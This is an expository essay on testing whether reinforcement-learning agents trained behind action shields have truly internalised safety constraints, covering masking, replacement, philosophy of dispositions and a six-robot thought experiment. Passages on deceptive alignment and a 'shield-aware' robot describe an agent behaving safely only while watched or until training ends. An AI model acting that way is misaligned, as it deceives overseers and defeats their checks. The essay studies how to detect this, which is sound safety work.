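# Measuring whether a reinforcement-learning agent has internalised an external safety constraint

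## What an action shield does to a learning agent

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Some of the trials can wreck equipment or injure people, so engineers who train agents for robots, vehicles or power grids sometimes add an action shield, a second program that stops dangerous actions before they take effect. An agent trained behind a shield can behave safely from its first step, but it may only be relying on the shield and not have learned to avoid the danger. Researchers say that an agent has internalised the safety constraint if it would keep to it without the shield because of what it has learned about the hazard. This is hard to measure because a working shield suppresses most of the behaviour that would reveal the difference.

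### The learning loop

An agent acts in an environment, which may be physical or simulated. The environment is always in some state, which for a robot includes its position, its speed and anything else that affects what happens next. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms repeat the same cycle, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes for robots. The agent observes the state and takes an action, then observes the next state and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions using its policy, a learned function that assigns a probability to each available action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the expected sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Many tasks break up into episodes, each with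 a beginning and an end, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze (Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*).

In an invented example, a robot has to cross a walkway beside a drop, and it earns its reward by reaching the far end. Each crossing is an episode of 100 steps. On 90 of them, the robot is far enough from the edge that no single move can take it over. On the other 10, it is at the edge, and a sidestep would make it fall. The example resembles *Cliff Walking*, a well-known exercise in Gym, a library of test environments, which is adapted from an example by Sutton and Barto. In that exercise, the agent must get from one bottom corner of a 4-by-12 grid to the other. A cliff fills the squares between them, and a fall sends the agent back to the start.

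A real robot cannot start again after a fall, so ideally it should learn without falling. Penalising each fall does not achieve this, because the agent has to fall to receive the penalty. A penalty also does not guarantee safety after training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that makes the best choice it knows may choose an unsafe action. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross a slippery grid next to lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for entering the lava. The agents without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

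### Before the choice or after it

Computer scientists first proposed shields to enforce safety rules on running reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They compute the shield before training begins, from a formal statement of what must never happen and a coarse model of how the environment can evolve. They also require the shield to interfere as little as possible, so it forbids an action only if that action could endanger safety.

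Könighofer and colleagues describe an algorithm that starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state from which the environment could force the agent into that set, whatever the agent did. It repeats this until the set stops growing. Outside the final set, the agent always has some way of staying safe, and the shield permits exactly those actions that keep it outside. A shield may therefore act long before anything looks wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues mention a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake well before the edge. They also work through a full example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened and can let in up to two litres a second. Their shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because six more litres might arrive before it could be closed.

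A shield can go in one of two places. A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses. Suppose that at the edge of the walkway the robot's policy gives probability 0.6 to stepping forward, 0.3 to the fatal sidestep and 0.1 to standing still. The pre-shield works out which actions are safe in the current state and passes the agent a list, usually called an action mask. The mask sets the probability of the sidestep to zero and scales up the others so that they sum to one. Stepping forward now has probability 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and standing still has about 0.14. The agent then draws its action from these two.

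A post-shield acts after the agent has chosen an action. The robot draws from its original probabilities, so it picks the sidestep in three cases out of ten. The shield checks the choice against the state and lets it through if it is safe, or substitutes a safe action if it isn't. The designer chooses the substitute, and Pranger and Könighofer list a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the agent itself values most. The environment responds to the substitute, and the agent receives the resulting state and reward. Designs differ in whether they credit that reward to the agent's own choice, which affects what the agent can learn. Pre-shields need an algorithm that accepts a mask, but post-shields work with any learning algorithm, and even with a finished policy that no longer learns. Alshiekh and colleagues remark that the agent "does not even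 need to know that it is shielded".

Engineers in several fields have developed such devices under different names. Masks computed from a formal model descend most directly from the original shields. In Pranger and Könighofer's version, software calculates, for every action in every state, the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The mask removes actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. Run time assurance, which comes from aerospace and control engineering, typically pairs the main controller with a monitor and a simple, trusted backup controller that takes over when the monitor predicts a violation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) is a tutorial on the method. Control barrier functions suit continuous actions such as motor commands. The designer writes down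 a function h of the state that is zero or more wherever the system is safe, and at each step a filter makes the smallest change to the command that stops h from falling too fast. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) sets out a discrete-time form in which the next value of h must be at least a fixed fraction of the current one, so a system that starts inside the safe set can approach its boundary but not cross it.

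*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods with hard guarantees by whether they mask unsafe actions, replace them with some safe action, or project them onto the nearest safe one. Masking is pre-shielding, while replacement and projection are post-shielding. A barrier-function filter is a type of projection.

### Proposed and executed actions

Each of these devices separates the proposed action from the executed action, which are the same in an ordinary agent. The proposed action is the one the policy would take if nothing intervened. The executed action is the one that reaches the environment after the shield has acted, so it depends on both the agent and the shield. Control engineers give the two actions different symbols, and Hobbs and colleagues call them the desired and the actual input.

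Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with a case in which the safe outcome was not due to the controller, a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A run time assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, and the flight ended without a crash.

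The same mistake is easier to make with a learning agent, because nothing as dramatic has to happen. For example, two robots might cross the walkway, both with a post-shield that replaces the sidestep with a step forward. At all ten edge steps, one robot proposes a step forward and the other proposes the sidestep. The shield lets the first robot's actions through and replaces the second's, so both walk straight along the edge and reach the far end. If they propose the same actions on the other 90 steps, a camera would record no difference between them, and neither would have fallen after a thousand crossings.

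The formal definition of a good shield requires it to work regardless of the agent's policy. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) treat a shield as a policy transformer, which takes in a policy and returns the one actually executed. They call a shield strongly safe if it returns a safe policy for every input, including a policy that picks actions at random and one that heads for the drop whenever it can. If such a shield's model of the world is right, the shield alone guarantees a clean record, so the record carries no information about which policy went in. Hobbs and colleagues make the corresponding point for control systems. Safety is a property of the closed loop, which comprises the controller and the system it steers, and an assured mechanism guarantees it "regardless of the chosen primary controller".

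Limited experiments support this. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, with five learning algorithms. All the methods kept the system safe, but performance varied with the method, and replacement did best on average. A perfect safety record under the shield describes the agent and shield together. If it tests either one, it tests the shield, because a safety failure would have shown that the shield's model was wrong.

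Pre-shields make the separation harder to see. A masked agent never outputs a forbidden action, so its log contains no rejected proposals. But the policy in the earlier example gave the sidestep a probability of 0.3, and the mask removed that probability without changing the network. An investigator has to look at the probabilities before the mask applies to find out what the agent would have proposed.

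The shield will probably also shape what the agent learns, not merely hide it. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the shield and the environment can be treated as a single new environment, so long as the shield's corrections follow a fixed rule. A learning algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in an ordinary environment will therefore find the best policy in the combined one, but that policy is suited to a world with the shield in it. The robot in effect trains on a walkway with a railing, and the best way to cross that walkway may not involve avoiding the edge.

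### Why it matters what the agent learned

If shields were fast, exact and always present, one could perhaps leave the matter there. They are often none of these.

A shield must finish its computation within each control step. Yang and colleagues note that barrier-function filters usually solve an optimisation problem every time the robot acts, which is difficult on a humanoid with limited computing power. On aircraft, engineers can install only processors that meet limits on size, weight and power and withstand vibration and radiation, and Hobbs and colleagues report that simpler mechanisms may then be preferable to optimal ones. Formal masks do most of their computation before training, but the amount of computation grows with the number of states, and Pranger and Könighofer say that their current software can handle only small state spaces. A policy that stays away from the boundary of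 the safe region without a shield needs none of this computation at run time.

Shields can also block safe actions. A shield with hard guarantees permits only actions it can verify as safe, and Krasowski and colleagues stress that this set may be smaller than the full set of safe actions. The original kind of shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state with nonzero probability, which, as Heck and colleagues observe, may rule out most actions in a random environment. Even if a shield allows a small total risk, Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, it cannot both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy unchanged. A policy may be safe because it takes a risk in one branch of events and none in another, but the shield has information only about the branch that occurs, so it cannot verify that the policy would avoid risk in the other.

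A shield also depends on the accuracy of its model. Könighofer and colleagues warn that if the model wrongly classifies a state as harmless, the shield will not protect against reaching it. Suppose the shield on the walkway uses a map that puts the edge a hand's breadth too far out. It will approve a step into the air, and only the policy can prevent that step. Such errors are normal. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) starts from the premise that the conditions in which an agent perceives the world never exactly match the data engineers used to model its perception for the shield. *When World Models Lie* (2026) deals with filters that rely on a learned model of the environment, and adjusts the filter during operation according to estimates of the model's error. This improved safety in simulation and on hardware but required more computation.

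Finally, the shield may be off when the agent acts. Under the F-16 system's requirements, the pilot can turn it off, and it must not engage during landings or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Over-caution can also lead pilots to turn it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably be enough. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in deployment. Yang and colleagues deliberately remove theirs. They train a humanoid robot in simulation with a filter and a reward for safe proposals, then have it climb real stairs with no filter running. They add the reward because a policy trained with a filter alone "may never internalize the constraint", in which case the robot would carry out any unsafe proposals the policy still made once the filter was off.

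## What it means for an agent to have internalised a constraint

A claim that a robot has internalised a safety constraint is a claim about what it would do, and why, in circumstances that may not arise. For example, nobody might ever switch off the robot's shield, so its behaviour might never show that it has internalised the constraint. Philosophers call a property that concerns what a thing would do a disposition. Their usual example is fragility, because a glass can be fragile for a century without breaking. Since the 1990s they have argued at length about cases where something else hides an object's dispositions, and a shield hides a robot's dispositions in much the same way.

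### Masks, finks and mimics

The most obvious definition of a disposition is the simple conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out. A thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C held. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all accepted this analysis. Similarly, a robot is disposed to step off the edge of the walkway if and only if it would do so on reaching the edge. A robot with a working shield would not step off, so the analysis implies that it has no disposition to do so, however often it proposes the fatal sidestep.

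Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird raised the same difficulty in the 1990s with simpler objects. A carefully packed glass will survive a blow, although the packing has not made the glass any less fragile. Johnston called the packing a mask. Bird's word is antidote, because someone who takes an antidote can survive a poison that remains as poisonous as before. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, explains that a disposition normally needs both its causal basis, the properties of the object that produce the response, and a suitable environment to show itself. A mask interferes with the environment without changing the causal basis.

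A shield is a mask in this sense. The causal basis of the robot's choices lies in its network, and neither a post-shield nor a pre-shield alters the network at the moment when it blocks a sidestep. Each breaks the connection between the probabilities that the network computes and the action that reaches the environment. (The philosophers' term therefore covers both kinds of shield, and not only the action masks that engineers call by the same name.)

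A fink, by contrast, removes the disposition itself. C. B. Martin introduced finks in 1994 with the example of a device that makes a live wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it. Lewis (1997) remarks in *Finkish Dispositions* that a fast circuit breaker would have the same effect. Handfield and Bird illustrate the difference between finks and masks in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* with a household fire that could burn the building down if it got too hot. If a heat detector sets off a sprinkler, the fire loses its power to destroy the building, so the sprinkler is a fink. If the detector drops steel plates around the fireplace, the fire burns just as hot but cannot spread, so the plates are a mask.

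Martin's fink can also run the other way, making a dead wire live when something touches it. Testing a learning agent can have a similar effect. Suppose evaluators switch off a robot's shield but let the robot keep learning. It may learn from its first few falls to avoid the edge, and the evaluators will then report a disposition that the test itself produced. They can prevent this by freezing the network's weights during the test.

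A mimic makes an object behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Lewis's example is a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. A shield is a mimic as well as a mask, because it hides a reckless robot's disposition to step off the edge and so makes the robot outwardly behave like a careful one.

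### Whose disposition it is

Lewis gives another example, in which Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but anyone who bothers him gets hurt because he has a very big brother who is neither. Lewis does not want to call Willie dangerous. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother, because its causal basis is in the brother. Similarly, if a robot stays on the walkway only because a shield replaces its sidesteps, the safety belongs to the shield.

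This verdict rests on a principle that Lewis finds more plausible than the simple conditional analysis: exact duplicates, subject to the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. He imagines a sorcerer who watches over one glass from a production line, ready to protect it with a spell if anything strikes it. The glass is still as fragile as the unguarded ones beside it. Exact duplicates of a glass are hard to find, but an engineer can copy a robot's network in seconds and run the copy without a shield. If the copy walks off the edge, the shielded original was disposed to do so too. A removal test, in which evaluators run a shield-trained policy with the shield off, relies on this reasoning.

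Some philosophers defend the simple analysis. Choi and Gundersen argue that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. They would presumably also say that a reckless robot behind a shield is not disposed to step off the edge, only to step off it when unshielded. Lewis suspects that disagreements over masks may come down to "styles of book-keeping", and he seems to be right for the purpose of testing robots, since both sides expect the robot to fall when the shield is off. The dispute does show that a claim about a disposition is incomplete until it specifies the conditions.

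It must also specify which object has the disposition. Handfield and Bird describe a pile of uranium large enough to melt down, with a fail-safe mechanism that drops moderating rods into it when radiation rises. The uranium on its own is disposed to melt down, but the combination of uranium, rods and working fail-safe is not. Similarly, a clean record belongs to the robot and its shield together, but a claim of internalisation is always about the robot alone.

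Handfield and Bird argue from such cases that an object lacks a disposition if the mechanism that interferes with it is part of the object. They compare two people, Joon and Jim. Joon's body cannot digest lactose, so he stirs the missing enzyme into his milk. He is still lactose intolerant, but the added enzyme masks it. Jim's body produces the enzyme, so he isn't intolerant. A robot behind a shield resembles Joon, and one whose own network stops the sidestep resembles Jim. Michael Fara disputes the general principle, holding that a thing can sometimes have both a disposition and an internal mask for it.

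An agent can internalise a constraint even if part of it still favours the unsafe action. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) describes Aristotle's distinction between the virtuous person, whose inclinations agree with what is right, and the merely continent person, who acts rightly against a contrary inclination. One part of a robot's network might favour a sidestep while another part detects a drop and overrules the first. Such a robot would be continent at best, but it would keep the constraint by itself and because of the hazard, which is enough for internalisation. An engineer might still worry about how reliably the overruling works.

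### Four strengths of claim

Someone who says that a shielded robot has internalised its constraint could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that, in situations it met during training, the robot proposes only actions that the shield allows. Investigators can check this while the shield runs by examining the proposed actions or the unmasked probabilities.

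A stronger claim is that the robot would cross the same walkway safely without the shield. A small rate of unsafe proposals matters much more for this claim. If the robot gives the sidestep a probability of 0.01 at each of the ten edge steps, 99 per cent of its proposals at the edge are safe, but without a shield it would still fall in nearly one crossing out of ten. Dependence means that an agent needs its shield to behave safely and successfully.

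A robot that crosses the walkway safely with its shield off may still depend on something else outside it for its safety. Bird considers excluding antidotes by redefining a poison as a substance that kills when no antidote is present, but objects that nobody can list every antidote. Similarly, evaluators can turn off the shield, but they may not have thought of other things that could be preventing falls, such as a kerb along the walkway or a low speed limit in the motors.

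A stronger claim is that the robot stays safe when circumstances change, such as on other walkways, in poor light or on a wet surface. A single conditional expresses this poorly, because a robot may cope with most changes and fail with a few. Manley and Wasserman's account of dispositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, suits it better. They propose that a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. One robot can then be more disposed than another to stay on the path. But someone has to choose the cases and decide how much each one counts. If a robot crosses 95 out of 100 simulated walkways, its score of 95 per cent applies only to walkways generated by the same method.

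The most demanding claim is that the robot is safe because its network represents the hazard and acts on that representation. Things with the same disposition can have different causal bases. Some objects are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. Two robots could be equally safe on a hundred walkways, one because its network computes where the ground ends and the other because its network responds to something that happens to accompany an edge. Any robot that is reliably safe by itself has some causal basis for this in its network, but the most demanding claim is true only if that basis is a representation of the hazard.

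It also needs a standard for what counts as representing a hazard. Zare discusses four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2025 for treating an internal state of a language model as a genuine representation. They translate fairly well to the walkway:

- Accuracy: what an investigator decodes from the network about the drop is reliably correct.
- Coherence: the decoded facts fit together, so that the network does not place a drop and firm ground in the same spot, and the answer stays the same when the robot sees the drop from another angle.
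- Uniformity: one method of decoding works for different kinds of drop, such as a stairwell and a loading dock.
- Use: the representation helps to determine the action, so that altering it changes what the robot does.

According to Zare, Herrmann and Levinstein complain that existing studies tend to pursue one condition in isolation. A decoder trained only for accuracy may pick up something that merely coincides with the fact it is meant to detect.

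The stronger of these claims do not always guarantee the weaker ones. A robot may represent drops, act on that representation and still fall in fog because it did not see the edge. Zare's formal model separates an agent's estimate of its situation from the policy that acts on the estimate, and the fall in fog is a fault in the estimate. Conversely, a robot that never moves is safe on every walkway without representing anything. Internalisation also depends on the reason for the behaviour, so safety across changed circumstances is evidence of internalisation but not the same thing.

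### Internalising a rule and modelling it

A network can contain information about a rule without being governed by it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) draws this distinction for learned systems that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside them. This internal objective, called the mesa-objective, may differ from the training objective, called the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected sum of rewards.

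"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes two ways in which the base objective, the one used in training, can enter a learned system that has an objective of its own. In internalisation, training adjusts the system's own objective until it agrees with the base objective, in new situations as well as familiar ones. In modelling, the base objective becomes part of the system's knowledge of the world, while the system's own objective may remain different. A robot's network could model a shield's rule perfectly in this sense, predicting every intervention, and might use those predictions to rely on the shield instead of avoiding unsafe actions itself.

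Modelling can also produce good behaviour that lasts only as long as training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent on a 3-by-3 grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can modify the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two, it escapes modification and can go to B in the other three. An agent that knew this would best serve its own objective by behaving well until training ended. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It requires the agent to have an objective that extends beyond the next training update, to have some model of what training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification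 to end.

A small network that steers a robot along a walkway probably meets none of these conditions, and it may not be an optimiser at all. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. If a network has no objective of its own, the constraint can only be built into its policy. The distinction then reduces to whether information about the hazard controls the action or is merely present, which the condition of use tests.

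### Six robots with the same record

Zare observes that a language model's compliant answer could come from a stable representation of the relevant value, a heuristic tied to signs of evaluation, a reward-seeking shortcut or a deceptive policy. A robot's safe crossing could have a similar range of explanations. Suppose six robots have the same post-shield, which replaces the sidestep with a step forward, and a line of red paint marked the edge throughout their training. All six walk the same straight route, including the ten steps along the edge, without falling.

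The hazard-avoiding robot's network represents the drop and steers the robot away from it. This robot is the only one of the six that has internalised the constraint.

The shield-reliant robot proposes the sidestep at the edge and the shield replaces it, so a log of proposed actions would be enough to distinguish this robot from the others. If it gives the sidestep a probability of 0.3 at each of ten edge steps, its chance of crossing safely without the shield is 0.7 to the power of ten, or less than 3 per cent.

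During training, the penalty-avoiding robot received a negative reward, called an intervention penalty, each time the shield had to act. It has learned to avoid whatever triggers the penalty, so its proposals are only as safe as the shield's rule.

Hubinger and colleagues give a parallel to the paint-avoiding robot, which keeps away from red. In their example, an agent earns its reward by reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red, so the agent may learn to reach red things instead of doors. If it then enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may competently go to the red objects. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, and later experimenters have studied similar failures as goal misgeneralisation.

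The passive robot almost always moves straight ahead. It stays out of the drop because it doesn't step sideways anywhere, and on this walkway its passivity doesn't hurt its performance.

The shield-aware robot proposes safe actions only when its inputs indicate that it has a shield or that somebody is watching. It may be reasoning like the agent on the grid, but it doesn't have to be. If its camera could see a status light throughout training, the network may simply have learned to propose safe actions when the light is on.

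The table shows how each robot would fare after four changes, assuming that it sees well and that its description is complete. "May fall" means that nothing prevents the robot from taking a fatal sidestep.

| Robot | Shield off | Shield off and paint removed | Shield on, but an unpainted drop beside the path is missing from its map | Crate on the path, with firm ground around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
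| Hazard-avoiding | Safe | Safe | Safe | Walks round |
| Shield-reliant | May fall | May fall | May fall | Walks round |
| Penalty-avoiding | Safe | Safe | May fall | Walks round |
| Paint-avoiding | Safe | May fall | May fall | Walks round |
| Passive | Safe | Safe | Safe | Stops |
| Shield-aware | May fall if it detects the change | May fall if it detects the change | Safe | Walks round |

Three robots cross safely without having internalised the constraint, and no single change separates the hazard-avoiding robot from all the others. Switching off the shield exposes the shield-reliant robot, but it exposes the shield-aware robot only if that robot can tell that the shield is off. Real agents may also combine these behaviours. For example, one might avoid the drop in daylight and rely on its shield after dark.

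The passive robot is easy to overlook because it passes every test that counts only falls. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) offers a way to treat passivity as a failure. It distinguishes capabilities, where more is always better, from propensities such as risk aversion, where an agent can have too little or too much. It models the probability of success at a task as proportional to σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where θ is the strength of the propensity, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, and a sets how sharply success drops off at those limits. The probability is highest when θ is midway between l and u.

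Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless agent takes the $500 gamble, which is worth $5 on average, and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10. They tested their model on language models, but the same reasoning applies to robots. Falls show only whether a robot is below the lower limit on caution. To find out whether it is above the upper limit, evaluators have to give it a task that requires some movement near a hazard and record whether it finishes.

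### Avoiding the drop and avoiding the penalty

One might object that the hazard-avoiding robot and the penalty-avoiding robot differ only in how we describe them. If the shield acts exactly when a robot is about to step into the drop, then avoiding the drop and avoiding the penalty require the same action in every state, and it would be pointless to ask which one the robot is "really" doing.

Handfield and Bird discuss a puzzle of Saul Kripke's that has the same form. Don means addition by the word "plus". Van means a different function, "quus", which agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. As long as they are only given sums with numbers below 57, their answers are the same. But their dispositions already seem to differ, because if someone asked for 68 plus 57, Don would answer 125 and Van would answer 5. Kripke denied that such dispositions could settle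 what Don and Van mean, and Handfield and Bird reject one attempt to answer him. For the robots, it is enough that they would act differently, whether or not they mean anything.

The penalty-avoiding robot and the hazard-avoiding robot would behave differently wherever the shield's rule doesn't match the actual drop. If the shield's map puts the edge too far out, the penalty-avoiding robot may step off, but the hazard-avoiding robot will not. If builders fill in the drop and nobody updates the map, the hazard-avoiding robot can walk across the new floor, while the penalty-avoiding robot will still avoid it. Shields often contain both kinds of error, so the difference matters in practice.

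"Avoids the penalty" is also ambiguous. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training is finished, an agent's actions no longer depend on the training objective. A robot with a fixed network may therefore keep avoiding the places where penalties used to occur, and so pass a removal test. Another robot may have learned to detect whether penalties are still in force, and with the shield off it would behave like the shield-aware robot.

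The objection does hold in one case. If the shield's rule matched the drop in every possible circumstance, no behaviour could distinguish the two robots, and any difference would have to lie in their networks. One network might compute the distance to the edge while the other predicted the shield's response from some other cue. An investigator could look for this by altering each quantity and watching the robot's steps. But if both networks computed the same quantity and used it in the same way, calling it nearness to the drop or nearness to a penalty would make no difference.

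Kripke's example also shows a limit on what behavioural tests can establish. For any finite set of walkways, some rule like quus agrees with "avoid the drop" on all of them and departs from it on the next. Evaluators can design a test to rule out a rival explanation only if someone has thought of it. For example, they can rule out reliance on red paint if the agent stays on a walkway where that explanation predicts a fall.

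## What a shielded agent's training signal can teach it

A robot can learn to avoid a drop only if something in its training distinguishes stepping off from staying on. Without a shield, falling does this. A shield prevents the falls, which its designers consider an advantage. Pranger and Könighofer, who trained an agent to reach a goal while an adversary hunted it, note that the shield freed the agent from "discovering avoidance strategies through trial and error". But an agent that never has to discover how to avoid a hazard may not learn to avoid it. Whether it does depends on what the shield leaves in the training data, which differs between pre-shields and post-shields.

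### Masked actions

A policy network usually gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Policy-gradient algorithms sample an action, observe the return that follows (the discounted sum of rewards), and shift the logits in proportion to that return. With a return of 1, the sampled action's logit rises by one minus that action's probability, and every other logit falls by its own action's probability.

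Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through an example with four actions, numbered 0 to 3. Every logit is 1, so every action has probability 0.25, and any action ends the episode with a reward of 1. If the agent draws action 0, the gradient is [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25], which raises the logit of action 0 and lowers the others. If action 2 is forbidden, the mask replaces its logit with a large negative number, such as −100 million, and each of the other three actions has probability 1/3. Drawing action 0 then gives the gradient [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]. The third entry is zero because the mask's replacement is a constant, so changing the original logit no longer changes any probability.

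Huang and Ontañón prove that the gradient computed with masking is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. Their proof justifies masking for training an agent that will always have its mask, but it guarantees nothing about the unmasked policy.

For example, suppose that action 0 earns more than the others and training moves the logits to [3, 0, 1, 0]. The logit of action 2, the forbidden action, is still 1, where it started. With the mask on, the agent takes action 0 about 91 per cent of the time and never takes action 2. Without the mask, it takes action 2 with probability e/(e³ + 1 + e + 1), or about 11 per cent. A robot with that chance of a fatal sidestep at each of ten edge steps would fall in more than two out of three crossings.

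Further training might move the logits to [6, −1.5, 1, −1.5], which cuts the forbidden action's probability to 0.7 per cent. The robot would look much safer, but only because it had become more confident about action 0. Where the permitted actions are about equally good, training does little to separate them, and the forbidden action keeps roughly its original probability of one quarter.

In a real network the logits share parameters, so a forbidden action's logit can also change indirectly. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) writes the logit of action a in state s as φ(s)·w, where φ(s) is a list of features that the shared layers compute from the state and w is the action's list of weights. An update in one state changes w, which changes the action's logit in every state with overlapping features.

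Zabounidis and colleagues prove a theorem about training without a mask. Suppose an action is useless in every state the agent has visited so far, but valid in a state it hasn't reached. If the states' features overlap, the action's probability in the new state is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K grows with each training step. The agent in effect unlearns the action before first needing it, which they call valid action suppression. In Craftax, a game with 43 possible actions, descending works only at a staircase. Within 50 million frames, the unmasked agent's probability of descending at a staircase dropped from 1/43 to below 1 in 10,000.

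A mask prevents this suppression, but the same arithmetic can carry changes from states where an action is permitted to states where it is forbidden. Suppose the robot often sidesteps around crates in the middle of the path, and this raises the sidestep's logit there by 1. If the feature lists there and at the edge have length one and an overlap of 0.8, the logit at the edge rises by 0.8. In the four-action example, that would raise the forbidden action's probability from 11 per cent to about 22 per cent, without any influence from the drop beside the path. If sidestepping instead wasted time in the middle of the path and its logit there fell by 1, the same process would lower the probability at the edge from 11 per cent to about 5 per cent.

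Masking also gives the shared layers no training signal to separate states where an action is valid from states where it is not. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's activations in these two kinds of state and found that, under masking, the correlation stayed between about 0.8 and 1.

A policy can put high probability on actions that its mask blocks. Kristensen and Burelli (2020), in *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games*, trained an agent on *Lily's Garden*, where the player taps squares on a 117-square board to clear groups of matching pieces. The mask set the logit of every invalid tap to minus infinity. The agent's rewards rose quickly, but training collapsed after about 1.5 million steps. Before masking, the policy had put all of its probability on a blocked action, so no action had any probability once the mask was applied. This probably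 happened through updates to shared layers, since the mask stops any direct update to a blocked logit.

Kristensen and Burelli had more success when they gave the network the mask as an extra input and penalised invalid moves instead of blocking them. That agent reached its plateau after 0.5 million steps, compared with 4 million for a similar agent without the input. But it may have learned to read the valid moves from the mask, which would not help it if the mask were missing.

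### Replaced actions

In the simplest post-shield design described in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), the learning algorithm stores the proposed action with the reward and next observation that result from the executed action. If a robot proposes a sidestep and the shield substitutes a step forward, the training data record the sidestep as having moved the robot safely along the path.

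Most current algorithms compute an action's advantage, which is its return minus the policy's expected return from the same state. Suppose the robot at the edge steps forward with probability 0.6, sidesteps with probability 0.3 and stands still with probability 0.1. A step forward earns 1, standing still earns 0 and a fall earns −1, ignoring later rewards. Without a shield, the average is 0.3, so the sidestep's advantage is −1.3 and training sharply reduces its probability. With the shield, the sidestep also earns 1 and the average rises to 0.9. The sidestep then has the same advantage as the step forward, +0.1, so training makes it more likely even though it would be fatal without the shield.

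This result depends on which action the shield substitutes. If the shield made the robot stand still instead, proposing a sidestep would earn nothing and have an advantage of −0.6, so training would make that proposal less likely. An inconvenient substitute therefore acts as a penalty, even if nobody intended one. Hamilton and colleagues observe that backup controllers are usually worse at the task than the main controller, so such penalties may be common with run time assurance. They are less likely with filters that make the smallest possible correction.

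### Many proposals, one outcome

Filters of that last type create a problem that *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls action aliasing. Suppose the robot chooses a forward speed and a sideways speed towards the edge, and the shield allows at most 0.2 metres per second sideways. If the robot proposes 0.5 forward and 0.3 sideways, the nearest safe command is 0.5 forward and 0.2 sideways. Proposals of 0.5 or 2 metres per second sideways, with the same forward speed, have the same nearest safe command. All three proposals lead to the same next state and the same reward, so nothing in the data distinguishes a slight excess from a large one.

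In general, the safe actions form a convex set, and the filter moves an unsafe proposal to the closest point on the boundary. Where the boundary is smooth, the unsafe proposals moved to a given point all lie on a line perpendicular to the boundary. At a corner, they fill a wedge called the normal cone. For example, if the shield also caps forward speed at 0.8, every command that exceeds both limits becomes 0.8 forward and 0.2 sideways. Along a smooth boundary, the agent can still learn which forward speed is best, because changing it changes the executed action, but it cannot learn this within the wedge, where the executed action stays the same.

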